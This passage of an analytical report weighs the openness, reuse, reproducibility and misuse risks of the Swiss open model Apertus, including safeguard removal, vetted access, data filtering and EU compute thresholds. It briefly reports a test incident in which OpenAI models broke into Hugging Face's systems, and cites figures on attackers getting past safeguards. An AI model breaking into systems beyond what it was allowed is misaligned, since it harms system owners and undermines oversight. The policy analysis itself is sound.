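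The missing details should be easy to add, but the episode is a good example of inspection finding a fault. Finding this one didn't require full openness, since closed developers must publish the same kind of summary. Full openness also lets readers compare the summary with the scripts that built the data.

### Who uses Apertus

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus from Hugging Face more than four million times. Downloads don't measure use, because one organisation can download the same files repeatedly and many people try a model only once. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 external deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. These figures are better signs of adoption, but they come from the project itself.

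AI Singapore's SEA-LION project, which adapts models to Southeast Asian languages, is probably the best example of reuse for the reasons the leaders give. Teo said his group wanted to know what data went into the model. SEA-LION has also adapted other models, though, so full openness helps its work but isn't required.

EPFL's MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical models, uses Apertus as one of its starting points. It provides less independent evidence because EPFL co-leads the initiative. Medicine is also the field where Fan and colleagues found the clearest drawback to respecting opt-outs, so MeditronFO's developers may have to make up for missing medical text.

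The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers from its migration office. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives test results from Artificialy, the company that built the tool. The 8B model scored 90% before further training on translations and 94% after it, compared with 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout. Artificialy was testing its own product, and compared a specially trained Apertus with an ordinary Llama. Still, the result shows that a small model can do a narrow job well on an organisation's own machines. Ticino needed open weights for this, but not open data.

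Researchers have made more use of what sets Apertus apart. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested checkpoints saved during the training of both the 8B and 70B models. In one experiment, the prompt contained examples with swapped labels, such as a positive review labelled "negative". As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following the swapped labels and using the usual ones, while their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. Testing only the finished models would not have revealed this switching.

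*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) uses 11 checkpoints of the 8B model to study how its internal activity differs between kinds of test. Both papers study Ai2's Olmo first, then use Apertus to check whether the findings hold for a second model. This role is modest but valuable, because few developers publish checkpoints from a run of this size. It is harder to find examples of outsiders using the training text itself, for instance to trace a bias to its source.

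### Whether anyone can repeat the training

The main training run for the 70B model took around 6 million GPU hours, not counting failures and other downtime, which would cost $12 million at an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU hour. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating it would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or nearly 9 million GPU hours with overheads. It is unclear whether anyone has tried, so the claim that the run is reproducible rests mainly on the published materials.

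Because Ai2 had published OLMo 2's training data, the Apertus team was able to repeat part of that model's training run, feeding the same text in the same order to models built with the Apertus recipe. The runs covered the first 20,000 training steps, or 40 billion tokens for a 1B model and 80 billion for a 7B model. The Apertus recipe matched OLMo 2's prediction error with 46% fewer tokens at the smaller size and 30% fewer at the larger.

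This experiment compared training recipes and did not check Ai2's results. Even the larger run used only about 0.5% as many tokens as Apertus's training, and a recipe that speeds up early learning may not produce a better model in the end. But the experiment would have been impossible with an ordinary open-weight model, and anyone can now do the same with Apertus.

Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, near the end of training, and the model's performance then jumps. Apertus's 8B model improved as expected, but the 70B model barely did. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the 70B model's peak learning rate too low, and say that a tight schedule kept them from testing more values. If they are right, some of Apertus's shortfall comes from an engineering choice rather than from openness or opt-outs. The final phase covered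 1.5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, so a group with roughly 600,000 GPU hours could rerun that phase from a published checkpoint with different settings.

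## The risks of releasing model weights

The checkpoints that let a university rerun part of Apertus's training are also available to people who want to misuse the model. Most of the case against releasing weights concerns the control a developer loses once they are public.

### What a developer gives up

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but can't recall them once they are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The framework is not written in opposition to openness. It is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself.

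The Swiss leaders' argument that inspection leads to better models is also weaker because released weights can't be recalled. If someone finds a fault in Apertus, the team can publish a corrected version, but the people running more than 100 adapted versions each have to decide whether to switch. OpenAI can fix a fault in ChatGPT for every user at once.

The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. A company with a closed model can look for signs of abuse and suspend accounts. When ti&m asked Jaggi how widely companies use Apertus, he replied that "we cannot track its use completely". He was talking about adoption, but the same is true of abuse. The registration step on Hugging Face doesn't help much, because the licence allows anyone who has the files to pass them on.

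People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy. Tse and colleagues add that retraining a model for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens its safeguards by accident. This is a practical concern for Apertus, which the team built for others to adapt.

The safeguards of closed models aren't reliable either. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. The provider of a closed model can at least notice the attempts and respond.

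In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an influential early case for caution, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that the risks of releasing some highly capable models could outweigh the benefits. They argued that developers should look for other ways to provide those benefits.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models and tools. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little risk if a search engine or an older model already explains it. They found too little research to estimate the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model's risks with those of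 existing tools.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI compared the larger one with existing closed and open-weight models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, and went ahead with it.

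The marginal-risk argument is strong for Apertus, which trails several models that anyone can already download. A person planning serious harm would have little reason to choose it. For models well below the frontier, Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-regulation by the industry and community. The leading open-weight models are a bigger worry because they now trail the best closed models by six months to a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Tse and colleagues cite.

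The argument is less reassuring for languages that other developers neglect. Apertus adds most to what is already available in those languages, so its marginal risk is probably highest there too. A model that writes good Romansh lessons can also write Romansh propaganda or scam messages. The team checked for propaganda in less common languages before the first release, but a manual check can cover only a few of them.

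Small increases in risk can also add up, a point Tse and colleagues take from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on over 100 experts. As an invented example, suppose each of ten successive releases made some kind of harm 5% easier than the one before. Each would look acceptable next to its predecessor, but together they would make the harm 63% easier. Comparing each model only with the last one therefore isn't enough.

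Schlag's May 2026 slides give "reducing the gap with leading open weight models" as an aim for Apertus 2.0. As that gap narrows, the Swiss team can rely less on Apertus being weaker than the alternatives.

### Cyberattacks and cyberdefence

In May 2026, *Use of AI in vulnerability management*, an assessment by Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concluded that AI makes hackers' work much easier, though the scale of autonomous attacks was unclear. In November, Netzwoche's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten erreichen die Schweiz* reported that the federal government had received its first reports of successful attacks on Swiss companies by people using AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

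In an October 2026 article for Swissinfo, Ibrahim described Apertus as a possible tool for both defenders and criminals. An open model could help defenders because they can adapt it and run it on their own machines during an attack. They don't have to send details of a break-in to another company or depend on that company's rules about what its model may discuss.

*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter that the education company DeepLearning.AI published in July 2026, gives the example of a serious cyberattack that users of a closed model launched unintentionally. Guardrails prevented other closed models from helping the defenders, and an open-weight model helped instead. This appears to be the incident described in the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*, in which OpenAI's models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform that distributes Apertus.

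The incident is good evidence that refusals can hinder legitimate security work. It is weaker evidence for releasing model weights, since a closed model with fewer restrictions for approved defenders might have worked just as well. OpenAI began offering a similar model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to selected companies in August and had no plans for a general release, according to Netzwoche's *OpenAI lanciert Security-KI für ausgewählte Partner* (2026).

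Large companies have taken up the defenders' case too. In July 2026 Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, according to IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says the alliance will give defenders "greater visibility and control". That may be right, but some members have a commercial interest in open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that people run them on.

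Apertus itself probably matters little to attackers or defenders so far. Binaghi, whose firm builds on it, told Swissinfo that it still trails other open-weight models at agentic work, which automated attacks and defences would both require.

A benefit to defenders in one field doesn't necessarily extend to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding software flaws help both attackers and defenders, and cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. A software company can send out a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best.

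### Which benefits need public weights?

The benefits of full openness don't all depend on the same component, and several don't require weights that anyone can download.

| Benefit | What outsiders need | Could vetted access provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the training data | The data, or scripts to rebuild it | Yes, without the weights |
| Testing for bias or harmful answers | A running model | Yes |
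| Studying a model's inner workings | Weights, ideally with checkpoints | Yes, for approved researchers |
| Keeping sensitive documents in-house | Weights | Yes, for approved organisations |
| Adapting the model without permission | Public weights | No |
| Protection against the developer withdrawing the model | Public weights | No |

Under vetted access, the developer decides who may use a model or download its weights. Ticino's government could have received Apertus this way and still kept its migration papers on its own machines. The researchers who compared Apertus's checkpoints could have applied for access to them.

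The initiative could publish its data and code while keeping the weights private. Outsiders could still do most of the data audit, but this wouldn't fully prevent misuse, because an organisation with enough computing power could use the data and code to train a similar model. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the memorisation test on the planted book excerpts unless the team gave them access to the model.

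Developers can also give vetted partners access before releasing the weights publicly. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is the company's own account, but the sequence gives outsiders time to find problems before an irreversible release.

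The main drawback of vetting is that someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. A well-known university will qualify more easily than an independent programmer or a school in Nigeria, and a developer might also turn away its critics. Even approved users remain dependent on the developer, which can change the terms or end the programme. By contrast, SEA-LION's developers could build on Apertus without asking anyone in Switzerland for permission, and they can keep their version if the Swiss project closes.

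The argument about concentrated power also rests on this independence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models distribute power and reduce single points of failure, but warns that they allow misuse nobody can monitor. Sanders and Schneier see Apertus as a public alternative to corporate AI. A public institution could offer such an alternative as a closed service, but it would then control everyone's access. Public weights limit the initiative's own power as well as that of OpenAI or Alibaba, which matters because the project has so little political oversight.

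Governments also have strategic reasons for wanting open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of the French company Mistral, whose commitment to open weights supports France's aim of sovereignty through international collaboration. The Swiss position also emphasizes independence, but goes further on publishing data and code. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release if the model crosses set limits for harms such as biological or cyber attacks. But in the statements covered here, Schlag, Jaggi and Bosselut don't name a capability that would lead them to keep Apertus's weights private.

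Releasing the current version publicly seems reasonable to me on balance, because it adds little risk and some users need independence.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Removing safeguards added after pretraining is easier than teaching a model dangerous material it never learned. A developer can therefore filter that material out of the training data, so that every copy of the weights lacks that knowledge.

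In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without material relevant to biological weapons. The models trained on this filtered data did no worse on unrelated tests, and they resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining meant to teach them the missing knowledge. That was more than ten times the resistance achieved by earlier methods that developers apply after pretraining.

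A model whose training data has been filtered can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available, but they also say that researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

Filtering is probably harder to use against cyberattacks, so its success in biology may not carry over. Hacking draws heavily on general programming and reasoning, which developers want to keep, while building a biological weapon depends more on specialist knowledge, which is easier to leave out.

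EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS say that the Apertus team removed personal data and "other undesired content" before training, and Schlag's slides list "toxic & harmful content". These filters are no substitute for one aimed at dangerous knowledge. A privacy filter protects people whose details appear on web pages, and a toxicity filter, which targets abusive or hateful language, would probably keep a politely written explanation of how to make a poison.

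When ti&m asked Jaggi about abuse, he discussed hallucinations and values but named no measure against misuse. Later, in answer to a question about data quality, he mentioned a classifier that removes "problematic or toxic content". The question about abuse also covered hallucinations, misinformation and bias, so his omission doesn't prove that the team has no plan.

Developers have to filter out dangerous material before a model learns it. The team built Apertus 1.5 by continuing to train the 1.0 models, so a new filter at that stage couldn't reliably have removed what those models had already learned. Apertus 2.0 will be a new base model, so its training is the natural time to add a filter for dangerous knowledge.

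### The EU threshold and Apertus 2.0

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A standard estimate of that number is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the weights should change.

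For Apertus 1.0 70B, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 63% of the threshold. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported using 6 million GPU hours, which allows a rough check. Each chip would have averaged about 290 trillion operations per second, or about 30% of its rated peak, which is plausible for a large training run.

Apertus 1.5 70B had processed 17 trillion tokens by the end of its continued pretraining, which raises the estimate to 7.1 × 10^24. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out some of the computation for long texts, and post-training adds a little more, but the current model is probably still below the threshold.

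Crossing the Act's computation threshold would add to the team's legal duties. Below it, free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements, though their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Above it, developers lose that exemption and must also test the model against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing such risk.

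Some of these duties fit open weights badly. A developer can't easily report incidents involving copies it can't see. The Swiss team would also find it harder to leave jailbreak resistance to the companies that build products on Apertus, as it did with version 1.0.

Apertus 2.0 could cross the threshold, depending on its design. Jaggi told ti&m that it will use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which processes each token with only some of the model's parameters. N in the formula should count only these active parameters. Schlag's slides describe a model up to ten times as large as Apertus 1.0 at the same deployment cost, which suggests up to 700 billion parameters in total, with perhaps 70 billion or fewer active.

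The team hasn't published the final design, so the last two rows of this table are only illustrations.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Possible 2.0, fewer active parameters | 70 billion of 700 billion | 20 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 |
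| Possible 2.0, more active parameters | 100 billion of 700 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Using the total of 700 billion by mistake would give 8.4 × 10^25 for both illustrations, more than eight times the threshold.

The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough indicator of how dangerous it is. A mixture-of-experts model can be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation, and removing dangerous material from the training data barely changes the count. Apertus 2.0 could therefore stay below 10^25 operations and still need much closer testing for misuse than its predecessors.

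Its size would also affect who could run it. Even if only 70 billion parameters are active at a time, the machine normally has to hold all 700 billion in memory. At two bytes each, that is 1.4 terabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the current 70B model. Most casual misusers would be unable to run the full model, but so would many of the schools and local governments the initiative wants to serve. Schlag's slides propose training small models to imitate the large one, which would help those users but also make some of its abilities available to people who want to misuse them.
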